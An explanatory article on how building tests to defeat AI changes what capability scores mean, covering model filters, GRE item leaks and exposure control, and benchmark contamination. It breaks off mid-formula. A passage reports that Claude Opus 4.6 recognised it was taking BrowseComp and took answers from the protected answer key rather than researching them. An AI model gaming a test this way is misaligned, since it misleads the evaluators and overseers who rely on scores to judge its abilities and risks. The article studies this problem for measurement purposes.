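# What capability tests measure when their tasks are built to defeat AI

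## What a capability score is taken to mean, and how tests are built against AI

A capability test for artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers run an AI system on the tasks, count its successes and read the total as a measure of something the system can do, such as programming or legal reasoning. A benchmark is a capability test that many groups share so that they can compare systems. Zhu notes in *One Capability or Many?* (2026) that leaderboards also influence purchasing decisions and the attention of regulators.

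Makers of benchmarks, exams and hiring tests now often choose or design tasks because current AI systems fail them. These AI-resistant tasks keep a test informative for a time, but they also change what a score means. A reader who overlooks this may think a system is weaker than it is.

In one small example, a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether he should walk or drive. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that all four recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be at the car wash.

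Models may get this question wrong even if they know the unstated requirement. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) suggests that the explicit number leads them to judge whether the distance is walkable and overlook the requirement. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) gives a reason to take this explanation seriously. It reports an experiment in which Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 answered a 100-metre version of the question under three different sets of instructions, 20 times each. The model was correct 0 times under one set, 6 times under another and 20 times under the shortest, which contained only a scheme for structured reasoning. It was also correct in all 100 further tries with the short instructions. Because the model was the same throughout, its failures under the longer instructions are weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

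### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI, in exams and personality tests. They distinguish a test's score from its construct, the ability the test is meant to measure. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) treats the capabilities of language models the same way: we can measure a person's height directly with a tape measure, but we can measure reasoning only through its effects on scores.

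Construct validity is how far the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick argued that validity is a property of what the scores mean, not of the test itself. For example, a high mark on a written exam about the rules of the road is good evidence that somebody knows the rules but poor evidence that they can drive.

Messick described two main threats to validity, and one test can suffer from both. Irrelevant difficulty is anything that makes a task hard but isn't part of the construct. His example is a test of subject knowledge with a heavy reading load, on which weak readers who know the subject get marks that are too low. Under-coverage means that the test leaves out parts of the construct, as when an arithmetic test contains only addition. Bean and colleagues (2025) say in *Measuring what Matters* that a benchmark's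 tasks should represent all the important aspects of what it measures. They reviewed 445 benchmarks, and according to Zhu, only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity.

Whether a difficulty is irrelevant depends on the claim being made from the score. If the claim is about how well a chatbot serves ordinary users, the test should capture how much surrounding instructions affect its answers to the car wash question. For a claim about the most the model can do, that sensitivity is irrelevant difficulty and makes the score too low. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities usually need to make claims about the most a model can do, because a determined user can try many prompts.

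Scores can also be too high for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 only the answer options from 11,990 multiple-choice questions in Ukraine's examination for judges. The model picked the right option 38% of the time, against 25% for guessing, evidently because some options looked more like real law than others.

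### Three ways of building against AI

One approach is to keep a test's items (its individual questions or tasks) or their answers private, or to replace them regularly. This protects the score because a model that met an item in its training data may reproduce the answer without being able to work it out. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, gives such contamination as a reason to protect or update test sets. Exam boards have long had the same worry about people, and they limit how often they show an item because one that circulates among candidates stops measuring what it did (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*). Hiding items need not make a test harder. New, easy questions can stay in, so the test can still cover the whole ability it is meant to measure. The drawback is that outsiders cannot inspect the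 hidden items.

Makers can instead write a pool of candidate items, run one or more AI models on them, and discard the items that the models solve. The rule for discarding is called a model filter, and the models whose answers count form the panel. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, is a well-known example. A model filter preserves room at the top of the scale. Without that room, a benchmark reaches saturation, where it no longer separates the best systems. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study in which 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. But a filter does not prevent under-coverage, and can easily cause it, because it removes everything that models already do well.

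The oldest remedy is to change the test conditions, for example by moving a university assignment into a supervised room and keeping the same questions. The work is then better evidence of what the student who handed it in can do. Ding (2025), in *Designing AI-Resilient Assessments Using Interconnected Problems*, compared marks in three data science courses with 117 students. They scored 90–100% on homework done with AI and about 30 percentage points lower in supervised exams. Time pressure and nerves probably account for part of that gap, so it doesn't isolate AI's contribution.

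Peh and colleagues, who are developing a commercial test of how well people work with AI, have a simple model of what happens if the conditions let AI in. Suppose that anyone who cannot do a task pastes in the AI's answer. Let *F* be the probability that a person can do the human part, and *c* the success rate of the AI's answer alone. The probability of passing is then

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *F*.

When *c* is 0.5, an item matched to a candidate's level gives a third as much information about that candidate as it would if *c* were zero, so an examiner needs three such items instead of one. When *c* is close to 1, almost everyone passes and the item measures almost nothing about them. Not all real candidates will copy, but the formula explains why examiners care so much about what AI can do alone.

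It also explains why an item that defeats AI can suit an exam but not a benchmark. An examiner who wants to keep AI out can welcome a layout quirk that confuses a chatbot, as long as it doesn't affect students. In a benchmark, the same quirk is irrelevant difficulty, because the chatbot's score is the result being reported.

### What selection does to a score

Call the full pool of candidate items the domain, and let *w* be the share of them that a filter keeps. For any score that is an average over items,

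domain score = *w* × score on kept items + (1 − *w*) × score on dropped items.

*Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) uses this identity for the difference between two models' scores, with the excluded share as the weight. The identity also holds for a single model's score.

Suppose a filter keeps 20% of the items, and a later model scores 30% on those and 95% on the rest. Its score on the whole domain is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 95 = 6 + 76 = 82%. Both figures are correct, but the 30% covers only the kept items. A reader who knows only the published 30% and the share kept can only place the domain score between 6% (if the model fails every dropped item) and 86% (if it solves them all). Test makers could find the domain score by running new models on the dropped items too. Li found that benchmarks rarely report what their construction left out. In an audit of ten widely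 used benchmarks, seven excluded between 20% and 99.97% of the units they could have evaluated, although mostly through fixed eligibility rules rather than model filters.

The domain in this formula is only the pool of questions that somebody wrote. If the writers were already trying to produce hard questions, even the 82% applies only to hard questions, not to a whole subject such as chemistry.

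Which items a filter keeps also depends heavily on the models used to filter them. Ovcharov tried to clean the judges' examination by dropping every item that Haiku answered correctly from the options alone in at least five of eight tries. On the remaining 8,128 items, Haiku's score without the question fell to 20%, below chance. GPT-5.6, which had played no part in the selection, still scored 52% on them without seeing the questions. Ovcharov was filtering out a shortcut rather than selecting for difficulty, but when a test keeps items because models fail them, that failure is likewise established only for the models that were tried.

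### Differential item functioning

Two groups may score differently on a test item because they differ in the ability being tested, or because something else about the item makes it harder for one group. To tell which, exam boards compare test takers of similar overall ability, usually those with similar total scores. If one group still succeeds at a clearly different rate, the item shows differential item functioning. Messick thought the main purpose of these analyses was to find group differences in difficulty unrelated to the ability being tested.

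Boards treat a large difference as a warning. *A DIF Primer* (Zieky, 2003) describes the rules at the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation. Its staff sort items into three categories, and may put one from the worst category into a test only if the test plan requires it and they can document why the difference is fair. If staff find such an item after candidates have sat the test, reviewers who did not work on the test examine it, and the organisation removes it from scoring if it may be unfair. Smarter Balanced's *Chapter 3 Test Fairness* sets out a similar review for American school tests. Neither organisation treats the statistic as proof of bias. Zieky gives the example of a question about breast cancer that women find easier than men of similar ability do. The question is fair in a nursing exam, where everyone ought to know the answer, but perhaps unfair in a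 test of general knowledge.

Designers of AI-resistant tests look for the same pattern between people and machines. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, searched for it in a 22-item chemistry test that 931 school students had taken. They gave the test 20 times to each of six chatbots, an older and a newer one from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. On item 6, which requires interpreting a partial diagram of particles in a solution, 92% of students and 48% of chatbot attempts were correct. The gap remained after a logistic regression that controlled for overall ability. On item 17, about the conservation of matter, 48% of students and 98% of chatbot attempts were correct.

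A board that saw either gap between two groups of students would send the item for review. A teacher who wants homework that chatbots cannot do would keep item 6 and drop item 17. Item 6 may still be a good chemistry question, since chemists do have to read incomplete diagrams, but a test becomes less valid if it keeps many items like it and loses the items on conservation of matter. Zeinfeld and colleagues acknowledge that the method also has a weakness here. It assumes that humans and chatbots share one scale of ability, but a human and a chatbot with equal totals may have quite different strengths.

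### Four readings of a score

People use capability scores to judge at least four things: how capable a model is, how it ranks against other models, how it compares with humans, and how capabilities change over time. Selecting tasks to defeat AI can distort each of these judgments, though not equally.

When tasks are built to defeat AI, a score is most likely to mislead if it is read as a level of capability, as the example with 30% and 82% shows. Rule-out tests rely on this reading, since evaluators take a failure as evidence that a system lacks a dangerous capability.

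Rankings are more robust than scores. If model A leads model B by 5 points on the kept fifth of the items, B must lead by more than 1.25 points on the dropped items to be ahead on the whole domain. That can happen, but models that do better on one set of tasks mostly do better on others. Zhu found an average rank correlation of 0.79 between twelve benchmarks, covering academic questions and paid professional work. Part of that agreement reflects newer models being better at nearly everything, so it is weaker evidence about two models released in the same month. Li tested for reversals directly on a benchmark in which programs predict missing links in WordNet, a database of word meanings. Restoring the entries that the benchmark had left out reversed one of 15 pairs of models, and that reversal disappeared when Li adjusted for how many links the entries had. However, those exclusions did not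 depend on any model's answers. A filter based on model answers can treat models unequally, because some of the ranked models may have been in the panel used to filter the items.

There is a good argument that selecting hard items improves rankings. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) points out that a benchmark made mostly of easy questions can give two models nearly equal scores even when they differ a great deal on hard ones. A test maker who cares about the hard questions is right to add more of them, but it is then a mistake to interpret the scores themselves as if the mix of questions had not changed.

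The chemistry test gives an idea of how much the choice of items can affect a comparison between humans and AI. Across all 22 items in Zeinfeld and colleagues' table, students averaged 71% and chatbots 76%. On the eight items where students did better, students averaged 81% and chatbots 52%. Nobody proposed using those eight as a test, and picking them after seeing the results exaggerates the effect. But a designer who keeps only tasks that people find easy and AI does poorly on is deliberately making a similar selection, so part of the resulting human lead comes from the selection rule.

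The trend in published scores can overstate how much models have improved across the whole domain. Suppose the filter in the earlier example used a single model and dropped exactly the items that model solved. The model then scored 0% on the kept items and 100% on the dropped ones, or 80% on the domain. The later model's 82% is an improvement of 2 points, while the published score rose from 0% to 30%. The steeper rise is more informative for anyone interested in the hardest tasks, and it may be real progress, but some of it may be luck. Sonnet 4.6, for example, answered the car wash question correctly in 30% of tries under one set of instructions. A model with that success rate on an item will fail a single try 70% of the time, and the filter will then keep the item. If the same model were run again on many such items, it would score about 30% without having improved. Test makers can measure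 this effect by running the panel again on the items they kept.

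## Computerised admissions tests: limiting how often a question is seen

The Graduate Record Examination (GRE) is an admissions test for American graduate schools. In the 1990s the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs it, began to face test takers who had already seen the questions. Benchmark makers now have the same problem with training data. Testing specialists call this test compromise, and their main defence is exposure control, which limits how often each question appears.

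### The leaks of 1994 and 2002

The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that the paper GRE was given only four times a year, with different questions each time. In November 1993 ETS introduced a computer-adaptive version that people could take on almost any day. An adaptive test chooses each question based on the answers so far, giving harder ones to people who are doing well. The score depends on both the difficulty of the questions and the number of correct answers. The adaptive GRE needed only about half as many questions per person as the paper test, but ETS could not write a new set for every day of the year, so it kept drawing on the same pool.

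*ETS and Test Cheating*, an article by the advocacy group FairTest, quotes court documents in which two ETS developers worried, a year before the launch, that candidates might each memorise part of the question pool and combine their knowledge. Another designer doubted that any amount of exposure control could prevent this. ETS nonetheless used a single pool until September 1994, and then a second.

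The test-preparation company Kaplan soon showed that the worry was justified. The details come from a judge's opinion in the lawsuit that followed, *Educ. Testing Serv. v. Stanley H. Kaplan, Educ. Ctr., Ltd* (Motz, 1997). Kaplan sent 22 employees to take the adaptive test in the second half of 1994. Four took it in August, when the first pool was in use. ETS changed pools in October, and another 18 then took the test, most of them within a few weeks around the start of December, and reported the questions they remembered. Kaplan compiled these into a list of about 200 questions then in use, which ETS received on 10 December.

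ETS suspended the adaptive test for the last week of December and offered it for only two or three weeks a month until August 1995. It began to rotate question pools and write new ones faster. It also sued Kaplan for copying its questions. According to Viadero (1998), Kaplan settled in January 1998 for $150,000 and agreed not to memorise and reproduce ETS questions again.

This is better evidence about organised groups than about ordinary candidates. Kaplan told the press that it had done nothing a normal student couldn't do, and Motz counted this among statements that were apparently misleading and perhaps false. But the president of ETS conceded, in a deposition quoted by FairTest, that one or two good memorisers could have given a later candidate a substantial advantage. The opinion mentions no rise in applicants' scores.

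Scores did rise a few years later. In August 2002 ETS announced that websites in China and Korea were offering live GRE questions and answers that test takers had memorised and reconstructed. According to its statement, reproduced in CERNET's *中国GRE考试转为笔试及考试暂停通知* (2002), an investigation covering more than 40 countries found breaches only in China (including Hong Kong), Taiwan and Korea. *Cheating scandal rocks GRE, ETS* (2002), a report in the student newspaper The Dartmouth based on an interview with an ETS vice-president, puts the rise in average scores at 100 points in China and 50 in Korea, on a scale from 200 to 800. Government Technology reported that verbal scores rose sharply but quantitative and analytical scores did not.

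Numerous graduate deans had complained of applicants whose English fell well short of their results, which is the best evidence against better English teaching as the explanation for higher verbal scores. It is less clear how many people cheated. In the South China Morning Post's *Students angry at US test changes*, a graduate of Tsinghua University said that most people studied for themselves and that the share of cheats was not especially big. Nobody can gain more than 600 points on the test's scale, so if leaks caused the whole 100-point rise in China, at least one candidate in six must have benefited. If those who benefited typically gained 300 points, the share was one in three.

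ETS returned to paper in these places from October 2002, holding two sittings in the first year and using each question only once. This protected the scores but was hard on candidates. The Korea Times (2011) reported that Korean students were travelling to Japan or the Philippines to sit the test at other times. The Harvard Crimson reported that the leaks also prompted ETS to spend four years and $12 million on overhauling the GRE, a plan it dropped in 2007 because it could not offer enough seats at test centres. According to *ETS offers taker-friendly revised GRE test* (Yun, 2011), fully computerised testing returned to the affected places only in August 2011, with a revised GRE.

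### Why adaptive tests overuse their best items

A larger pool helps less than one might expect, because an adaptive test does not use its pool evenly. In a common statistical model, the probability that a person of ability θ answers an item correctly is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.702 × *a* × (θ − *b*))).

Here *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination, meaning how sharply success rises with ability. The model also gives the item's information, a measure of how much an answer narrows down the person's ability:

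*I* = 1.702² × *a*² × *P* × (1 − *P*).

*Components of the item selection algorithm in computerized adaptive testing* (Han, 2018) explains the simplest selection rule, which is to give the item with the most information at the current estimate of the person's ability. *P* × (1 − *P*) is largest when *P* is one half, so the rule favours items that match the person's level. Among those, it strongly favours items with high discrimination, because *a* is squared. For a person whose ability equals the difficulty of two items, the one with *a* = 1.5 gives nine times as much information as the one with *a* = 0.5, so the weaker item may never appear. Because the test usually starts everybody at the same estimate, everybody would also get the same first question.

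Han simulated 2,000 people taking a 20-item test drawn from a pool of 400. With this rule and no exposure control, more than half of the pool went unused. Van der Linden and Veldkamp (2002), in *Constraining Item Exposure in Computerized Adaptive Testing with Shadow Tests*, simulated a 50-item adaptive version of the Law School Admission Test. Its pool had 353 units, each a single question or a passage shared by several questions. Without exposure control, 38 of these units appeared too often, in 70% of tests on average. A typical test therefore included about 27 of the 38, so anyone who had learned them in advance would have had a large advantage.

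### The Sympson–Hetter method

J. Sympson and R. Hetter proposed a method for limiting how often a question is seen in 1985. Their chapter in the Defense Manpower Data Center's *CAT-ASVAB Technical Bulletin #1* (2006) covers its use in the US military's computerised aptitude test. ETS researchers extended the method in *Controlling Item Exposure Rates in a Realistic Adaptive Testing Paradigm* (1993), before Kaplan sent people to take the GRE. In 2002, van der Linden and Veldkamp called methods based on it the de facto standard of the industry.

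The method adds a lottery between selecting an item and showing it. Each item has its own number *K*, between 0 and 1, and the test proceeds as follows:

1. The algorithm selects the most informative item among those that fit the content plan.
2. It draws a random number between 0 and 1.
3. If the number is below the item's *K*, the person sees the item. If not, the algorithm sets the item aside for that person and tries the next best one in the same way.

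If *P*(*S*) is the share of test takers for whom the algorithm selects an item, the share who actually see it is

*P*(*A*) = *K* × *P*(*S*).

Suppose the algorithm selects an item for 60% of test takers, and the test maker wants no more than 20% to see it. Then *K* must be 0.2 / 0.6, or one third. Out of 900 people, the algorithm selects the item for 540 and shows it to about 180. An item that the algorithm selects for fewer than 20% of people needs no limit, so its *K* is 1.

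The calculation has to be repeated, however, because the other 360 people now get a different item. Suppose that all of them, 40% of the total, get the same second item, which the algorithm previously selected for a different 15%. The algorithm now selects it for 55%, so its *K* has to fall from 1 to 0.36, which sends 35% of test takers on to a third item. Test makers therefore run the test on many simulated people, count how often the algorithm selects each item, adjust the *K* values and repeat until the exposure rates settle. Van der Linden and Veldkamp note that no formula gives the right values directly. Han adds that test makers should recompute them whenever the pool changes, even by one item.

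A cap on overall exposure can still allow heavy use within one group. If the algorithm selects a very hard item only for the most able fifth of test takers, a 20% cap lets all of them see it. Some later methods therefore set separate limits for each ability level. *S2A3* (2026) describes a system for high-stakes tests that aims to show each item to at most 1% of test takers overall and 10% at any ability level. In 100,000 simulated sessions, the most exposed items reached 1.09–1.24% overall and stayed below 6% at every ability level. The system uses Sympson–Hetter weights for the overall limit, and the small overshoot shows that these weights keep exposure only approximately to the target.

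Van der Linden and Veldkamp avoid the advance simulations by having the computer decide at random, before each person's test starts, which items are eligible. The computer then updates the probabilities as it records how often each item appears. Normally the new probability is the old one multiplied by the target exposure and divided by the actual exposure, up to a maximum of 1. If an always-eligible item has appeared in 50% of tests and the target is 25%, its chance of being eligible falls to one half. Test makers can then remove a leaked item without taking the whole pool out of service. Van der Linden and Choi, in *Improving Item-Exposure Control in Adaptive Testing*, later made the adjustment faster.

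### What exposure control costs

In principle, the test loses some precision each time the lottery rejects the best item, but the loss can be tiny. When van der Linden and Veldkamp applied a 25% cap to the law school test, all the overused items came down to within about a percentage point of the cap. The change in the error of the ability estimates was negligible, evidently because the pool contained enough good substitutes.

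*Improving item pool utilization for health professions examinations* compared the pure maximum-information rule with four methods that spread use more evenly across questions. The typical error in estimated ability was 0.204 under the pure rule and 0.210 or 0.211 under the others, an increase of about 3%. Error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so a fixed-length test would need about 6% more questions to offset this, or three more on a test of 50. The simulated tests varied in length, so the error figures may not reflect the full loss of efficiency.

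Strict exposure limits can reduce accuracy more at the extremes of ability. When Han capped exposure at 20% within each of six ability groups, error rose sharply for people more than 1.5 standard deviations from the average. The pool had few very easy or very hard items, so the algorithm had to give these people items that poorly matched their ability. In a normal distribution like the one in the simulation, about 13% of people are that far from the average. Errors at the top of the range are a particular concern for admissions tests because selective departments make many of their decisions there.

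The bigger cost is writing questions. Average exposure equals the length of the test divided by the size of the pool, whatever the selection method. A 20-question test drawn from a pool of 400 has an average exposure of 5%, and lowering that to 1% takes a pool of 2,000. Wainer (2000), in *Rescuing Computerized Testing by Breaking Zipf's Law*, argued that even this understates the difficulty. He found that with the exposure controls of the time, a pool had to grow exponentially for its security to grow linearly, which was not economically feasible.

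### What happens when people know the questions

An exposure cap works better against a tip from a friend than against an organised group. If every item in use appears in 20% of tests, one earlier test taker will have seen about 20% of a friend's questions. Kaplan sent 18 people to the second pool. In a group of that size, the chance that at least one person has seen a given item is 1 − 0.8¹⁸, or 98%. With 5% exposure it is still 60%, and with 1% it is 17%. Real groups would do somewhat worse, because people forget questions and those of similar ability tend to see the same ones.

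In *Severity of Organized Item Theft in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, Yi, Zhang and Chang (2006) likewise found that organised theft could do very severe damage, especially if the thieves took the test soon after a pool came into use. Of the three methods they compared, maximum information with Sympson–Hetter control was the most vulnerable, probably because it still relies on a fairly small set of informative items, even if it shows each one less often. Rotating several pools sometimes helps. In *The Effectiveness of Enhancing Test Security by Using Multiple Item Pools*, Zhang and Chang (2005) worked out the conditions under which several pools are safer than one large one.

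The effect of preknowledge on a score is easiest to see in a fixed test, where Peh and colleagues' formula also applies. Somebody who knows a share *k* of the answers in advance and would get a share *p* of the other questions right has an expected score of *k* + (1 − *k*) × *p*. A person who would normally score 50% but knows 60% of the answers in advance can expect 80%. In an adaptive test, remembered answers also lead to harder questions, which raise the score further if they have leaked too.

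Testing organisations can look afterwards for signs that a candidate had seen questions in advance. McLeod, Lewis and Thissen (2003), in *A Bayesian method for the detection of item preknowledge*, explored ways to detect such preknowledge from answers that depart from the expected pattern, such as a weak candidate succeeding on hard items that may have leaked. *Are Exam Questions Known in Advance?* describes a Bayesian method that updates the probability of preknowledge after each answer. On a 28-item test with 15 compromised items, the method identified 80% of the people with preknowledge and wrongly flagged 3% of the others.

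These figures would not justify cancelling scores automatically. If 50 out of 1,000 candidates knew questions in advance, the method would flag 40 of them along with about 28 honest candidates, so roughly two in five of those flagged would be innocent. Looking for leaked items may be safer than looking for cheats. *Compromised Item Detection for Computerized Adaptive Testing* reports that, in simulations, leaving out the answers to suspicious items significantly improved ability estimates. Choe, Zhang and Chang (2025), in *Sequential Detection of Compromised Items Using Response Times in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, also use response times, since someone who already knows an answer may give it unusually quickly.

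### Why the score keeps its meaning

Exposure control changes which of several suitable questions a person sees, but not what the test covers. In the usual procedure that Han describes, the algorithm first finds the questions that the content plan allows, then ranks them by how much information they provide, then applies the exposure limit. If the plan requires geometry and the algorithm sets aside an overused geometry question, it picks another geometry question. Van der Linden and Veldkamp brought the 38 overused units under the cap while keeping to all 433 rules about the law school test's content, question types and other features.

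The limit also does not depend on who gets an item wrong. An item that nearly everyone answers correctly can stay in the pool, and if a substitute is easier or harder than the item it replaces, the scoring adjusts for the difference. Exposure control therefore mainly reduces precision, making scores a little noisier without lowering them overall. A model filter, by contrast, lowers scores, and testing on more items chosen in the same way will not correct that.

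The methods for finding leaked items come closer to a filter, since test makers may remove items on which people do better than their ability predicts. But an easy item that 95% of people answer correctly is not suspicious if their ability predicts that rate, whereas a filter based on AI models would drop an item that easy as soon as the panel solved it.

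## BrowseComp and hidden test sets: keeping answers from models

Exposure control works on people partly because each candidate sees only a few questions and forgets some of them. An AI model usually takes the whole benchmark, and its developer can store the material and train the next model on it. Benchmark makers therefore try to keep the answers, and often the questions, out of models' reach, because exposure inflates scores.

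### How benchmarks leak

Benchmark questions published on the internet, or solutions discussed on a forum, can end up in the training data of later models. To help prevent this, Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, keeps bots away from its logs of models' answers. For FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, it shows the logs for only 10 public questions.

Developers can still get test questions that are hidden from the public, because commercial models run on the developer's own computers and an evaluator has to send every question there. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, point out that the developer may log the questions and later train on them, even by accident. They think human exams leak less because people's memories are limited. Kaplan had to send a group of people to get around that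 limit, whereas a log captures an entire test in one run. This shows only that developers have the opportunity to train on the questions, and they may well exclude such logs from training. The logs would also normally contain the questions without the answer key.

Models that search the web can find answers during the test. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for this on six sets of medical questions, mainly using Tongyi DeepResearch, an Alibaba agent whose searches and reasoning can be inspected. They distinguished three degrees of leakage. In the mildest, search results only point to the benchmark's files or to exam-preparation sites. In the next, the agent opens a page that contains the question's wording or source passage. In the worst, the page also contains the answer.

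On MedMCQA, an older set that many websites have copied, the agent found the question together with its answer in about 24% of cases. It answered 97.5% of these questions correctly, compared with 84.4% when its search results had only pointed to suspicious sites. If the two groups of questions were equally hard, the leaked answers added about 3 points to the overall score. Wang and colleagues estimated that leaks inflated scores by at most 4% on any of the six sets. The effect on MedMCQA is modest because the agent could already answer most of the questions. On a test where it normally scored 25%, leaking a quarter of the answers could add almost 19 points.

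### How BrowseComp's questions were made hard

OpenAI released BrowseComp in April 2025 to measure how well AI agents find obscure information online. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025) describes how people wrote its 1,266 questions. A writer started with the answer, such as a person or a place, and chose several properties that together fit only that answer. One question asks for a short-lived 1990s television series with one actor who was born in Tennessee, another who had immigrated from the Caribbean, and a third whose father spent over thirty years in law enforcement. It is easy to check a proposed series against these clues, but finding the right one may mean going through the casts of many others.

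BrowseComp's question writers made sure that another person could not answer each question within ten minutes. They also checked that ChatGPT, with and without web access, and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research agent all failed to answer it. The questions were therefore filtered against a small set of models, all from OpenAI.

Scores were low at first. Most systems in OpenAI's tests stayed below 10%, although the best reached about 50%. Allabadi and colleagues ran an open agent and two commercial ones, from Anthropic and Google, on 60 of the questions, and none answered any correctly. In February 2026 Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gave a score of 84%, so the test stayed hard for less than a year. Even that score covers only one kind of search, since few people looking for a train fare or checking a rumour would phrase their request as a riddle.

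### Claude Opus 4.6 and the answer key

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached some BrowseComp answers by unintended routes. *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, briefly describes how the model worked out that it was taking a test, and which one, and obtained answers from the protected answer key instead of doing the research the questions call for.

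Anthropic then ran an improved detection system over its results and corrected two scores. The system flagged three more such answers from the best single-agent setup. Anthropic counted all three as wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. The system flagged 11 from a multi-agent setup. Anthropic blocked the sources of the leaks and reran those questions. The agents still got eight right, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

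Each correction is three questions out of 1,266, or 0.24 percentage points. The sampling error of a score near 84% on a test this long is about 1 point, so the newly found cases made no practical difference. The eight successes on the second run also suggest that the agents could have found most of the answers legitimately. But the corrections cover only what the first detection system had missed, and Anthropic rechecked only its best single-agent setup. They are also weak evidence of how often a later model would do the same, since a model that is better at research may be better at finding answer keys too.

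This kind of detection system also cannot correct for facts a model learned in training. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that MiniMax M2.5, without any search tools, answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly in at least one of four tries. This can happen even when the questions are kept hidden, because a model trained on most of the internet may have learned the relevant facts there, in which case a test of search ability partly measures general knowledge.

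The same paper introduces 335 new questions, each of which depends on an obscure fact published within the previous 90 days. Without search tools, every model scored below 2%. With search tools, the 11 models scored an average of 29 points lower than on BrowseComp, with drops ranging from 14 to 36 points. DeepSeek v3.2 rose from last place to sixth. People found the two sets about equally hard, solving 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the new ones.

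Prior knowledge therefore probably explains much of the drop, and it affects the BrowseComp score far more than the answers Anthropic struck out. It may not explain the whole drop, because two sets that are equally hard for people can differ in difficulty for software, for instance if recent pages are harder for an agent to open. New questions will also lose their advantage over time, because later models will have been trained on text about the same events.

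### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench (2023) tests whether a model can repair real software. Each task starts from a problem reported in one of 12 public Python projects and later fixed by that project's programmers. The model gets the report and the old code, and its repair has to pass a set of tests. In 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks selected after engineers checked 1,699 for faults. In both versions, the tests are hidden from the model during a run, but the projects had already published them along with the fixes.

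In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. It covers 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 tries. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that the task never mentioned. For example, one task fails any repair that does not create a function called `get_annotation`, a name that is not in the description. In another 26, the tests checked for features missing from the description.

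The audit covered only tasks that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the other 362. Even so, the 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. A programmer who solved every task except these would score 83.6%, so the best models were already close to the highest score one could fairly expect. As models improve, faulty tasks also make up a growing share of their failures. Humanity's Last Exam has the same problem because some of its answer keys are wrong.

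The audit also found signs that models had seen the solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the task description for at least some tasks.

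GPT-5 could see the solutions while it questioned the models, so it could have revealed them. OpenAI used a second model to check for this in the strongest cases and reviewed the published examples by hand. The evidence that the models had already seen some solutions is therefore good, but it does not show how much this raised their scores. If all 31 of GPT-5.2's unlikely successes came from memory, they would account for 6.2 points of its score.

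SWE-bench Verified scores therefore contain errors in both directions, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. The scores could understate the ability of a model trained on little public code and overstate that of a model that had memorised many fixes. OpenAI tracks coding ability partly for its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from its models, where an underestimate could leave such a risk unnoticed.

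An independent audit suggests that such faults are widespread. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and it flagged major faults in 25.7% of the tasks. Removing the flagged tasks raised average performance on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9%. The exact rate of faults is uncertain because, when they checked an earlier version of the auditor against three lists of known faults, only 41% to 58% of its findings clearly matched an entry, though some of the others may have been real faults missing from the lists.

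OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder signs of leakage. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws that recommendation. It reports that the best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If 30% are broken, a model can reach 80.3% only by passing at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these have tests so lenient that an incomplete fix passes, and on others models may guess or remember what the tests require.

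### Does secrecy preserve a benchmark?

Truong and colleagues recommend that test makers hide the questions and answers but publish what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does. The College Board, which runs the SAT admissions test, already works roughly this way. Outsiders still cannot check hidden tasks for faults the way they checked SWE-bench Verified.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tested whether secrecy at least delays saturation. Theirs is the study of 60 benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29. For each benchmark, they took the gap between the best and the fifth-best model and divided it by the statistical error of that gap. If the result is *R*, their saturation index is

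*S* = e^(−*R*²).

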